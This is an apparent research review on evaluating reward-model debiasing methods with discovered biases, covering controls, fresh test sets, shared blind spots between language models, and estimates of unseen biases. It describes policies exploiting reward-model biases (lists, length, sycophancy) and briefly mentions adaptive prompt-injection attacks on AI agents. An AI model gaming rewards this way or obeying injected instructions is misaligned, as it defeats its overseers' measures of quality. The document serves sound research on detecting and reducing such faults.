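An attribute that appears in none of 1,000 sampled responses could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%. Starting from that rate, with a gain of one point and β at 0.2, the ideal policy would produce it 31% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate how likely the policy is to produce a rare pattern at a given place in a response, so they don't have to wait for it to appear. Developers could do the same for edited responses, and report results on very unlikely attributes separately instead of giving them a weight of zero.

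## Using discovered biases to test a debiasing method

Developers can train a reward model to ignore discovered biases, or they can keep those biases out of training and use them to test whether a debiasing method has also weakened faults that its designers didn't know about. Such a test could show whether extra training teaches a reward model to score responses on their substance or only to penalize the listed patterns, a question that the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues left open. But the test needs more than a count of how many biases found by a search the debiased model still shows, because that count can fall sharply even when the debiasing has done nothing.

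### When a test is fresh

A test of a debiasing method is fresh if the biases it covers played no part in designing, training or tuning the method. The surest way to keep a test fresh is to freeze the method before discovery begins, including the training data, the final weights, the strength of the correction and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of their reward models, then compared the final models on the same benchmark. The comparison may be fair if they treated both models alike, but neither score comes from a fresh test.

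The next step is to confirm the discovered biases on new prompts, because luck inflates the strengths measured during a search. If an attribute raised the reward by 1.2 points during the search and half of that was luck, the debiased model would show an effect of about 0.6 points on new prompts even if debiasing had no effect. A developer who measured only that model might credit the debiasing with the drop. Measuring the original and debiased models on the same new prompts avoids this mistake.

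Some discovered biases will be known ones under new names. BiasScope rediscovered length bias, and most of RewardExplainer's six mechanisms resemble items in its training material. If a debiasing method penalizes length, "verbosity padding" doesn't test whether it handles biases it wasn't designed for. Developers should compare each discovered bias with those the method targets and report the matches separately. Doing so would have separated three of the four changes in Pathmanathan and Huang's test from the fourth. Using a different rewriter from the one that wrote the training examples also helps, because a reward model can learn to recognize a rewriter's habits.

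Developers have to remove a bias from the test set once they train on it. They also have to remove it if they use its test results to choose between versions of a method, because the test has then influenced the design.

A test on the data used to fit a correction is almost certain to come out well. Lamparth and colleagues show this for corrections that estimate how much a reward model relies on a trait and subtract that amount. They approximate the reward as a weighted sum of measured traits φ, such as length and stated confidence:

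$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_j g_j\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The correction for trait i is then

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Repeating the estimate on the same responses gives trait i a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. However, a policy trained on r′ writes responses that combine the traits differently, and all the weights can be different on those responses. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. A fresh test should therefore include responses from a policy optimized against the corrected reward.

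### Which model to search

A developer can run the discovery tool on the original reward model, the debiased one, both, or a third model, and this choice can determine the result of the test.

Suppose a reward model might wrongly favor any of 40 attributes, and the original model favors 10 of them. The developer retrains it with a debiasing method that doesn't work. The new model also has 10 biases, but retraining has changed which ones. If the two sets of biases are independent, they have 10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5 in common on average. Suppose also that the discovery tool finds every bias in the model it searches.

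| Model searched | Biases found | Original model fails on | Debiased model fails on | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 75% fewer biases |
| Debiased | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | Four times as many biases |
| Both | 17.5 | 10 | 10 | No change |
| Third model, also with 10 independent faults | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No change |

The first row shows a misleading comparison. The developer searches the original model for biases, tests the debiased model on the ones found, and reports that the method removed three quarters of them, although the two models are equally biased. All ten biases are real faults of the original model, but they aren't a fair sample of the faults a reward model might have, so confirming them on new prompts doesn't correct the error.

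In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models to filter four datasets, removing the examples that simple classifiers built on the model's internal representations usually got right. The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model, but hardest for the model used as the filter and for others trained from the same base. A model tested on a set filtered with its own base almost always fell several places in the ranking, and never rose.

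Searching only the original model also can't reveal faults that the debiasing introduced. For example, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made a policy overconfident. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects five style biases at once, but for one of them, a preference based on the number of paragraphs, accuracy unexpectedly fell on the test pairs meant to be free of that bias. The researchers suspect that the corrections interfered with one another. Searching the debiased model could reveal such problems, but searching only that model would make it look worse than it is.

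Searching both models for biases and testing each model on all the biases found gives the right answer in the example. Both searches need to use the same number of proposed attributes, prompts, judge calls and repeated runs. If the tool found all 10 of the original model's biases but a shorter search found only 5 of the debiased model's, the combined test would contain 13.75 biases on average. The original would fail on 10 of them and the debiased model on 6.25, which a developer might mistake for a 37.5% improvement. Repeated runs matter because the search by Wang and colleagues seems to find different biases from one run to the next.

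A third model is useful for comparing many methods, because one search supplies a test that isn't aimed at any of them. But most of the biases found in it may be irrelevant. In the example, only a quarter are also faults in the model the developer wants to fix. *UNMASK* points to another option, which is to search the preference data without a model. This finds patterns that any reward model trained on the data might learn, but not faults that come from a model's architecture or from chance in its training.

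### Adding a retrained control

Developers can still use a search of the original model if they also train a control, which is a reward model that starts from the same base and gets the same amount of training, but without the debiasing. In the example, the control would also fail on 2.5 of the ten finds, so the ineffective method would show no advantage over it. If a method removed half of a model's faults, the debiased model would fail on about 1.25 of the finds. Developers should compare that with the control's 2.5 failures, not the original model's 10.

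This works because the search targeted neither the control nor the debiased model. A developer who searches both the original and debiased models can't just add an unsearched control, because it would fail on only about 4.4 of the 17.5 finds and look better than both searched models despite having just as many faults. A fair comparison includes only models that the tool searched with equal effort, or only models that it didn't search.

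The faults of real reward models aren't independent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that they inherit some of their values from the language models they start from. Suppose that 6 of each model's 10 faults come from a shared base model and shared data, and the other 4 are drawn independently from the remaining 34 attributes. The original and retrained models then share about 6.5 faults on average, and an ineffective method would seem to remove 35% of the biases instead of 75%. The control has to use the same base model and data, or it would exaggerate how much ordinary retraining changes.

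Bukharin and colleagues provide evidence that some faults are specific to a single training run. In their artificial setting, the target and the second reward model differed only in the random order of their training data. Their attack still found responses that the target scored above average and the second model scored low, and on test prompts every attack met their stricter standard for success. If a developer had used these responses to test the target and then presented the second model as a debiased version, shuffling the training data would have looked like a nearly perfect debiasing method. This is an extreme case, because the attack looks for responses on which the two models disagree, so it shows that such faults exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

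One control may not be enough, because in the 40-attribute example two equally biased retrained models would differ by at least two failures out of ten more than a third of the time. Training several controls with different random seeds would show how much variation to expect. This variation is also a reason to freeze the method before testing it. If a developer tried 20 equally biased versions against the same ten finds, there would be about an even chance that at least one version passed all ten.

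Debiasing methods that involve no retraining need a different control. Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's hidden states, and Sun and colleagues switch off features. The rest of the model stays the same, so its faults don't change at random as they would with retraining. But any disturbance of the hidden states could weaken a bias, so a suitable control would remove a random direction of similar importance, or switch off features that are equally active but unrelated to the targeted bias.

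The measure also has to be comparable across models. If debiasing halved every reward, it would halve the measured strength of every bias without changing which response scores higher. Developers can divide the strength by the spread of each model's rewards for ordinary responses, or count how often the attribute reverses a correct preference. They should also check for overcorrection, since a model that now penalizes a harmless attribute would do well on a test that counts only undeserved rewards.

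### A lesson from attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have long faced a similar problem. A small change to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier misidentify it. Many published defenses stopped the attacks that existed at the time but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defense, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. The final adaptive attack therefore plays the same role as a final evaluation on test data.

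*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a defense's success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited use as evidence. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defenses, so the attacks may fail against a new defense for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Designers soon began to include adaptive attacks in their evaluations, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recently published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports partly breaking another defense with techniques that were already well known.

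The pattern has continued with language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examines defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several defenses had low failure rates against fixed attacks, but attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time once the attacker could observe the results and revise the hidden instructions. Researchers studying LLM judges have been slower to adopt this kind of test. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broad assessment of judges' robustness, does not test attacks designed for a known defense, leaving them to future work.

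A list of known biases is like a fixed set of attacks. Reward models may have no human attacker, but a policy in training plays a similar role, because training favors whatever the current reward model overrates. Correcting the reward model changes what the policy can exploit. This is a reason to search the debiased model for biases and to adapt the search to the debiasing method. If the method corrects for length, one could prompt the language model that proposes attributes to suggest ways a short answer might earn an undeserved reward.

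Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning for the particular defense. So if an automated search finds no serious faults in a debiased model, that is weak evidence that none remain. The evidence would be stronger if the search used several different kinds of tools and people adapted them.

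*Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends taking the most successful attack for each image instead of reporting the average success of each attack. The difference could be large for reward models. Suppose a test contains ten biases and each reverses the correct preference in 10% of pairs. The average failure rate is 10%, but if the biases act independently, at least one reverses the preference in about 65% of pairs. A policy can learn to use different traits for different prompts, so the 65% figure may better reflect what it could exploit.

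The comparison is limited because a debiasing method can be worthwhile if it only reduces the number or strength of biases, whereas a defense against attackers may be useless if a single attack gets through. A search of the debiased model will nearly always find some bias, so the result means little unless researchers run the same search on a comparison model.

### JudgeBench-Pro

JudgeBench-Pro, which Lai and colleagues built with BiasScope, is the closest thing to a published test set of discovered biases. They took ten biases discovered in Qwen2.5-1.5B and had a language model rewrite the wrong answer in each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs to display each bias, producing 6,200 variants. Filtering based on Qwen3-32B's errors, followed by human review, reduced these to the 1,178 pairs in the benchmark. Agreement among the reviewers was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

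Lai and colleagues tested five judges on both benchmarks.

| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

They report the average result inconsistently. In their introduction, they write that the average error rate on JudgeBench-Pro is 25.9% higher than on JudgeBench, but in their evaluation section they give 25.9% as the error rate itself. The averages in their table are 27.4% for JudgeBench and 53.2% for JudgeBench-Pro, so 25.9 is the difference in percentage points.

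Some of that difference comes from the filtering. Lai and colleagues kept only the pairs that one strong model got wrong in both orders, and these are likely to be difficult for other models whether or not the rewriting had any effect. Suppose that half of all pairs are hard, so that every judge guesses, and half are easy, with an error rate of 5%. A judge's overall error rate is then 27.5%. If one model's errors in the two orders are independent, keeping only the pairs it gets wrong both times leaves almost nothing but hard pairs, and another judge's error rate on them would be about 50%. That rise is nearly as large as the one Lai and colleagues report, even though the wrong answers in this example haven't changed.

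GPT-4o chose the wrong answer three times out of four, which is more often than guessing would explain, so something about the wrong answers must lead it to choose them. The cause could be the discovered biases or persuasive mistakes that were already in the original answers. Lai and colleagues write that they checked by hand that the misjudgments came from bias, but the procedure they describe mainly establishes whether the two answers in a pair differ, not why the judge chose the wrong one. Applying the same filter to the original 620 pairs and testing the five judges on the pairs that remained would separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the selection.

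The choice of filter could also affect the ranking of judges. Given what Phang and colleagues found, JudgeBench-Pro probably underestimates Qwen3-32B and its relatives. None of the five judges is a Qwen model, which avoids the worst of this problem, but Phang and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the choice of filter even when they left out the filter's relatives. The reviewers also consulted two of the five judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, on ambiguous pairs.

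JudgeBench-Pro measures how often existing judges fail, and Lai and colleagues didn't use it to test a debiasing method. It could still serve as a third-model test, because its biases came from a small Qwen model. A developer could freeze a method, check that it hadn't trained on these ten biases, and compare the debiased judge with a retrained control. The filtering would matter less in that comparison, because it would make the test equally hard for both judges.

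### Training judges on BiasScope's finds

Lai and colleagues used their discovered biases as training material for debiasing. They had the teacher model rewrite the rejected responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to display the biases found in a particular judge. They then trained that judge with DPO to prefer the chosen responses. As a control, they trained another copy of the judge on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows error rates on RewardBench.

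| Judge and training | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.2% | 35.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B, original pairs | 3.6% | 44.2% | 16.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B, rewritten pairs | 2.5% | 35.5% | 5.1% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 4.4% | 46.0% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original pairs | 6.4% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
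| Llama-3.1-8B, rewritten pairs | 3.6% | 48.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

Training on the rewritten pairs lowered error rates by only 1.0 points for Mistral and 1.2 points for Llama compared with the untrained judges, or about 30 and 36 pairs out of 2,985. The gaps over the control were larger, at 7.3 and 2.9 points, because the control did worse than no training at all. The improvement over the untrained judges came mostly from reasoning questions, while errors on safety questions rose for both judges. Untrained Mistral had an error rate of 14.3% on RewardBench in this test, but 34.7% in Lai and colleagues' earlier test of the effect of length. They don't explain the difference, which is far larger than the gain from debiasing.

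BiasScope found the biases in these judges' mistakes on rewritten RewardBench pairs, so the training targeted weaknesses that appear on those questions. RewardBench is therefore not an independent test of the training. The leakage is indirect, because the training pairs came from another dataset, but a separate benchmark would have avoided it.

RewardBench also measures general accuracy rather than bias. Lai and colleagues would have had to add the discovered biases to new answers and compare the judges before and after training to show that the training weakened those biases. They would also have had to run BiasScope again on the trained judges to show that it helped with unlisted ones. Training another copy on rejected responses that the teacher had polished without adding biases would show whether the discovered biases mattered.

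### RewardExplainer's gains over an equal-data control

For each bias that RewardExplainer identified in a reward model, He and colleagues sampled 500 preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. A second call to GPT-4o checked that only the rejected response had the bias and that the chosen response was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, which had six identified biases, 775 of the 3,000 pairs (about a quarter) passed this check and a length limit. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. They also fine-tuned a control on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

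They tested the models on RewardHackBench, which two of them had helped create, and on JudgeBiasBench, the set of 12 named biases from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. Higher scores are better.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Equal-data control | Trained on discovered biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
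| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The control shows how much of the improvement came from ordinary data. FsfairX gained 7.6 points on RewardHackBench after debiasing, but ordinary data alone accounted for 4.6 of them, so at most 3.1 points can be credited to the discovered biases. For Skywork, the remainder is 0.4 points. The published percentages imply that RewardHackBench has 967 items, so this is a gain of four items and could easily be chance. On JudgeBiasBench, the advantage over the control was larger for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, at 5.3 and 4.4 points, but again negligible for Skywork.

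The results by category don't closely match the biases in the training data. One of RM-Mistral-7B's six mechanisms was a preference for polished, prestigious language, yet on RewardHackBench's style category the debiased model scored 75.1 and the control 75.7. The debiased model's largest advantage was on sycophancy, where it scored 78.6 and the control 72.4. This gap was mostly due to the ordinary data, which had lowered the control's score from 77.6. General accuracy on JudgeBench changed little, rising by 1.7 points for FsfairX and falling by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

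The control may also be slightly too weak. GPT-4o checked that the chosen response was better in each rewritten pair, but it did not check the ordinary pairs. Some of the advantage could therefore come from cleaner labels. A control using checked but otherwise unaltered pairs would rule this out.

He and colleagues trained on discovered biases and tested on named ones, in effect reversing the procedure for a fresh test. Their results are reasonable evidence that discovered biases make useful training data for some reward models. The results can't show what happens to biases that nobody has listed, because both benchmarks cover known types, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and the explainer's training data included datasets built around similar faults. Running the explainer again on the debiased models and their controls would have been a natural next step, though an explainer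 with different training would have made the test more independent.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have frozen a debiasing method and then tested it with a separate discovery tool. Recent studies mostly evaluate new methods with fixed tests. *ARES* (2026) uses an adaptive search to collect up to 4,000 failures and repairs a reward model with them, but evaluates the result on established benchmarks such as XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, and TruthfulQA. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) has a judge reconsider its verdict after reading an analysis of its possible bias, and tests this method on named biases such as sentiment. Sun and colleagues checked that their method also works on a bias unrelated to formatting, but they chose that bias themselves.

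In the closest case, Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacking policy against each retrained reward model until the attack stopped working. The comparison between reward models is fair because each was tested with the same kind of search, adapted to that model.

But Adv-RM both supplied the training data and tested the final model, so the result shows only that the reward model had become resistant to the kind of responses Adv-RM finds. The model may still favor triple spaces or invented quotations, which Adv-RM might never produce. Running the search by Wang and colleagues on the conventional and the adversarially trained models, with equal budgets, would test this directly.

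Methods that don't retrain the reward model would be even easier to test. The developer could choose the correction in advance, then search the same model with the correction on, with it off, and with a random correction of similar size. Searching each version three times would take nine runs. The developer would then test every confirmed bias on all three versions with new prompts. Running the judge would be the main expense.

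## Blind spots shared by discovery tools and debiasing methods

A debiasing method can look more effective than it is if the discovery tool used to test it misses the same biases as the method does, even when the developer freezes the method, trains a proper control and searches every model with equal effort. Suppose a reward model has 20 biases, of which a typical language model could describe 12. A debiasing method built on such a language model removes nine of the 12 and none of the other eight. A discovery tool built on a similar language model then finds 12 biases in the original reward model and three in the debiased one, an apparent reduction of 75%, when the true number has fallen from 20 to 11, or by 45%. A retrained control wouldn't expose the error, because the tool would find about 12 biases in it too.

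### Crome, a method that doesn't list biases

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2026) introduced Crome, a debiasing method for cases where nobody knows which attributes a reward model wrongly favors. For each prompt in the preference data, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) names a few attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model trains on each answer paired with its rewrite, with the better version as the winner.

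Crome also uses pairs with mismatched prompts. In one example, two answers about the themes of a play appear under a question about standards for connecting computer equipment. Both answers are useless there, so neither deserves a higher score. The loss for such a pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. If one answer contains a list and the reward model overrates lists, training will reduce that preference, although nobody has named it. A filter in Crome also works without naming biases. It keeps only the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

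There is good evidence that Crome weakens some biases that weren't specified in advance. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on reWordBench, which makes 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or odd punctuation. Average accuracy was 60.0% for an ordinary reward model and 73.1% for Crome. On RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, accuracy was 63.5% for the ordinary model and 83.2% for Crome. However, while Crome improved accuracy on 21 of the 23 reWordBench changes, accuracy fell by 31.1 points on the one that appends code.

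The mismatched prompts can correct a bias only if the two answers differ in the relevant attribute. If a share p of answers has the attribute, two randomly chosen answers differ with probability 2p(1−p). That is 50% if half of all answers have it, but only 0.2% if one in a thousand does. The preference data and Gemini's rewrites, which supply the answers, are unlikely to contain many triple spaces. The reward model could also learn to ignore an attribute only when an answer is off topic, though the improvement on ordinary prompts suggests that it applies at least some of what it learned to on-topic answers.

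The rest of Crome depends on the language model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the attributes it chose with five superficial ones, including emoji and length, accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly. When they used Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini, the gain on reWordBench shrank from 13.1 to 7.9 points. Both language models come from Google, as does Gemma 2, which they used to build this reward model, so the experiment can't show what another company's language model would add.

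A reward model can also learn unintended preferences from Crome's edits. In one published example, Gemini makes an answer about global warming more accurate partly by adding explanations. A reward model trained on many such edits might learn to favor elaboration, and a judge similar to Gemini might also mistake elaboration for accuracy. Gemini also wrote a more concise version of the same answer, which trains the reward model to favor concision instead, but most attributes may have no such offsetting edit.

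A discovery tool could share any of five parts with a debiasing method like Crome. The table compares Crome with two of the tools.

| Part | Crome | Search by Wang and colleagues | BiasScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names attributes | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A language model that reads scored responses | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Rewrites responses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast | Qwen2.5-72B |
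| Decides which version is better | The intended direction of the edit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Known correct answers |
| Prompts | UltraFeedback | 20 handwritten topics | RewardBench and JudgeBench |
| Pretrained base of the model under study | Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Four Qwen models and three others |

The search by Wang and colleagues would be a reasonable test of Crome because it uses different rewriters, a different judge and different prompts. BiasScope would be a poor test of a judge retrained on BiasScope's examples, because Qwen2.5-72B would have written both the training and test pairs. But using models from different companies helps only if those models miss different biases.

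### Biases that a language model doesn't propose

Wang and colleagues measured how often the first step of their search, in which a language model proposes attributes, misses a planted bias. They planted three biases, one at a time: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using Markdown headers, and using lists. They used the same ordinary reward model in both roles in the search, adding a fixed number of points to every response with the attribute in one role and subtracting the same number in the other. They also added random noise to both sets of scores, then checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

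Recall was highest when some of the sampled responses had the attribute and others didn't, and lower when nearly all or nearly none had it. This makes sense because the language model compares responses to the same prompt. If half of all responses have the attribute, a sample of six has a 97% chance of including responses both with and without it. If only 2% have it, the chance is 11%. Crome's mismatched prompts depend on the same kind of variation, so both the debiasing and the first step of the search can miss a rare attribute.

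The amount of noise mattered surprisingly little. For responses that open with "Sure", the language model could still propose the right attribute when noise almost hid the planted signal. Wang and colleagues infer that the model doesn't propose only attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may partly be naming familiar chatbot habits regardless of the scores. If so, these results overstate its recall for unfamiliar biases, because affirmative openings, headers and lists are among the best-known chatbot habits.

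The estimates are also imprecise because each condition had only ten trials. If the language model had proposed the attribute in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from 49% to 94%. The experiment also leaves out mutation, which led the search from a typo to triple spaces, so the full search may find rare biases more often than its first step does.

The choice of language model also affects how many biases a tool finds. Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope with three different models as the teacher. For the Llama-3.1-8B judge, Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases, GPT-OSS-120B found 19 and GPT-OSS-20B found nine. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the counts were 27, 19 and 17. Lai and colleagues don't report how many biases the teachers found in common. If the longest list contains most of the others, adding a second teacher gains little, but if the lists hardly overlap, every teacher misses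 many biases.

Lai and colleagues argue that the teacher's own preferences don't affect the results, because the teacher analyzes reasoning instead of stating which answer it prefers. But if the teacher doesn't identify a bias in a judge's mistakes, the test still won't cover that bias.

The choice of prompts can create a blind spot even when the language model is good. To check for known formatting biases, Wang and colleagues tested the Skywork reward model on seven formats. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, it favored only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. A debiasing method and a discovery tool that both used the broad mixture could miss the preference for lists. Popular datasets make such overlap likely. For example, Crome's training pairs and BiasScope's retraining pairs both come from UltraFeedback.

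### How often different models make the same mistake

There is much more evidence about whether language models give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing.

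Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and other shared traits. Developers choose strong models both to write training pairs and to look for biases, so they may be choosing the models whose mistakes are most alike.

Adding more judges therefore helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

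$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar judges one added, it could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On RewardBench pairs, which are closer to what a reward model has to judge, the nine were worth 2.0 votes. Even when all nine agreed on a label in the main test, they were wrong 9% of the time.

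Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a checker from another family may do little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%, while halving both error rates with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the overlap fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the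 overlap rose slightly.

These studies use questions with correct answers, and choosing a wrong answer is a different kind of mistake from failing to think of a bias. No one appears to have given several language models the same scored responses and compared which biases each failed to propose. The studies make it likely that different models miss some of the same biases, but they can't show how many.

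### Preferences that pass between related models

A language model that writes training data can pass on its style, and a judge model related to it may then reward that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this in chatbots. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

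Li and colleagues measured favoritism by comparing how often a judge preferred its own student with how often another judge preferred the same student. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above their 50% average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal.

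The score was higher when the model that wrote the data was more closely related to the judge. It was 19 to 22% when the writer had been trained on the judge's outputs, 8.9% when the two were different members of the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% when they were more distant relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The score also depended on what the language model contributed. It was 5.2% when the model only chose between existing responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO. Methods that have a language model write new responses, as Crome and BiasScope's retraining do, may therefore carry a greater risk than methods that only use its labels. Li and colleagues didn't train reward models, so the size of the effect in reward models is unknown.

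Much of the leakage seems to come from superficial features. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Yet the judges were poor at recognizing their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it favors them probably wouldn't help.

A reward model trained with Crome could learn to overrate the style of Gemini's improved answers. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this would count as a bias only if the judge disfavored that style. A judge related to Gemini might like the style as much as the reward model does, which would hide the problem, while an unrelated judge would be more likely to reveal it.

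### Reward models that share faults

Reward models can also have the same faults because they share a pretrained base or preference data. To separate these causes, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed. They then trained five reward models from each language model, so they could compare groups of reward models that had different bases with groups that shared one.

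Averaging the scores of five reward models worked better when each was built on a different pretrained model than when all five shared one. In a summarization test, best-of-64 selection produced summaries that beat ordinary ones 90% of the time with the first group, 87.3% with the second, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Changing only the random seed in pretraining was enough to make some of the reward models' faults differ.

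Other faults appeared in every reward model. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained on three of the five reward models, and for the policy trained on the average of all five. A policy trained on the average reward for summary quality doubled the length of its summaries. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

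*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share, so the policy ends up optimized for that bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average score of four evaluators from different model families still learned to earn undeserved rewards from all four.

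According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement between judges gives information about the errors specific to each judge but none about an error they all share. Adv-RM relies on such disagreement, so it would probably miss a preference for lists shared by both of its reward models.

### Estimating how many biases remain

If two discovery tools search the same reward model, the overlap between their results can suggest how many biases both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Say one tool finds 12 biases, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second tool found half of the first tool's 12. If it also finds half of all biases, its 10 finds imply a total of 20:

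$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the tools found 16 different biases, so about four remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that a bias found by one tool is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Shared blind spots violate that assumption. If the reward model had another 20 biases that neither tool could describe, the two lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 20 even though the true total would be 40.

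A less extreme dependence could also produce the same lists from a larger total number of biases. The table shows how strongly the two tools' successes would have to be correlated, across all existing biases, for this to happen.

| True number of biases | Found by neither tool | Correlation between the tools' finds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 14 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.38 |

Most of the correlations that Gorbett et al. and Kohli measured between language models' errors were in or near this range. The models made those errors when answering questions, so the correlations don't give the right correction for discovery tools. But they show that a plausible amount of dependence could raise the estimated number of unseen biases from four to 14 or 24.

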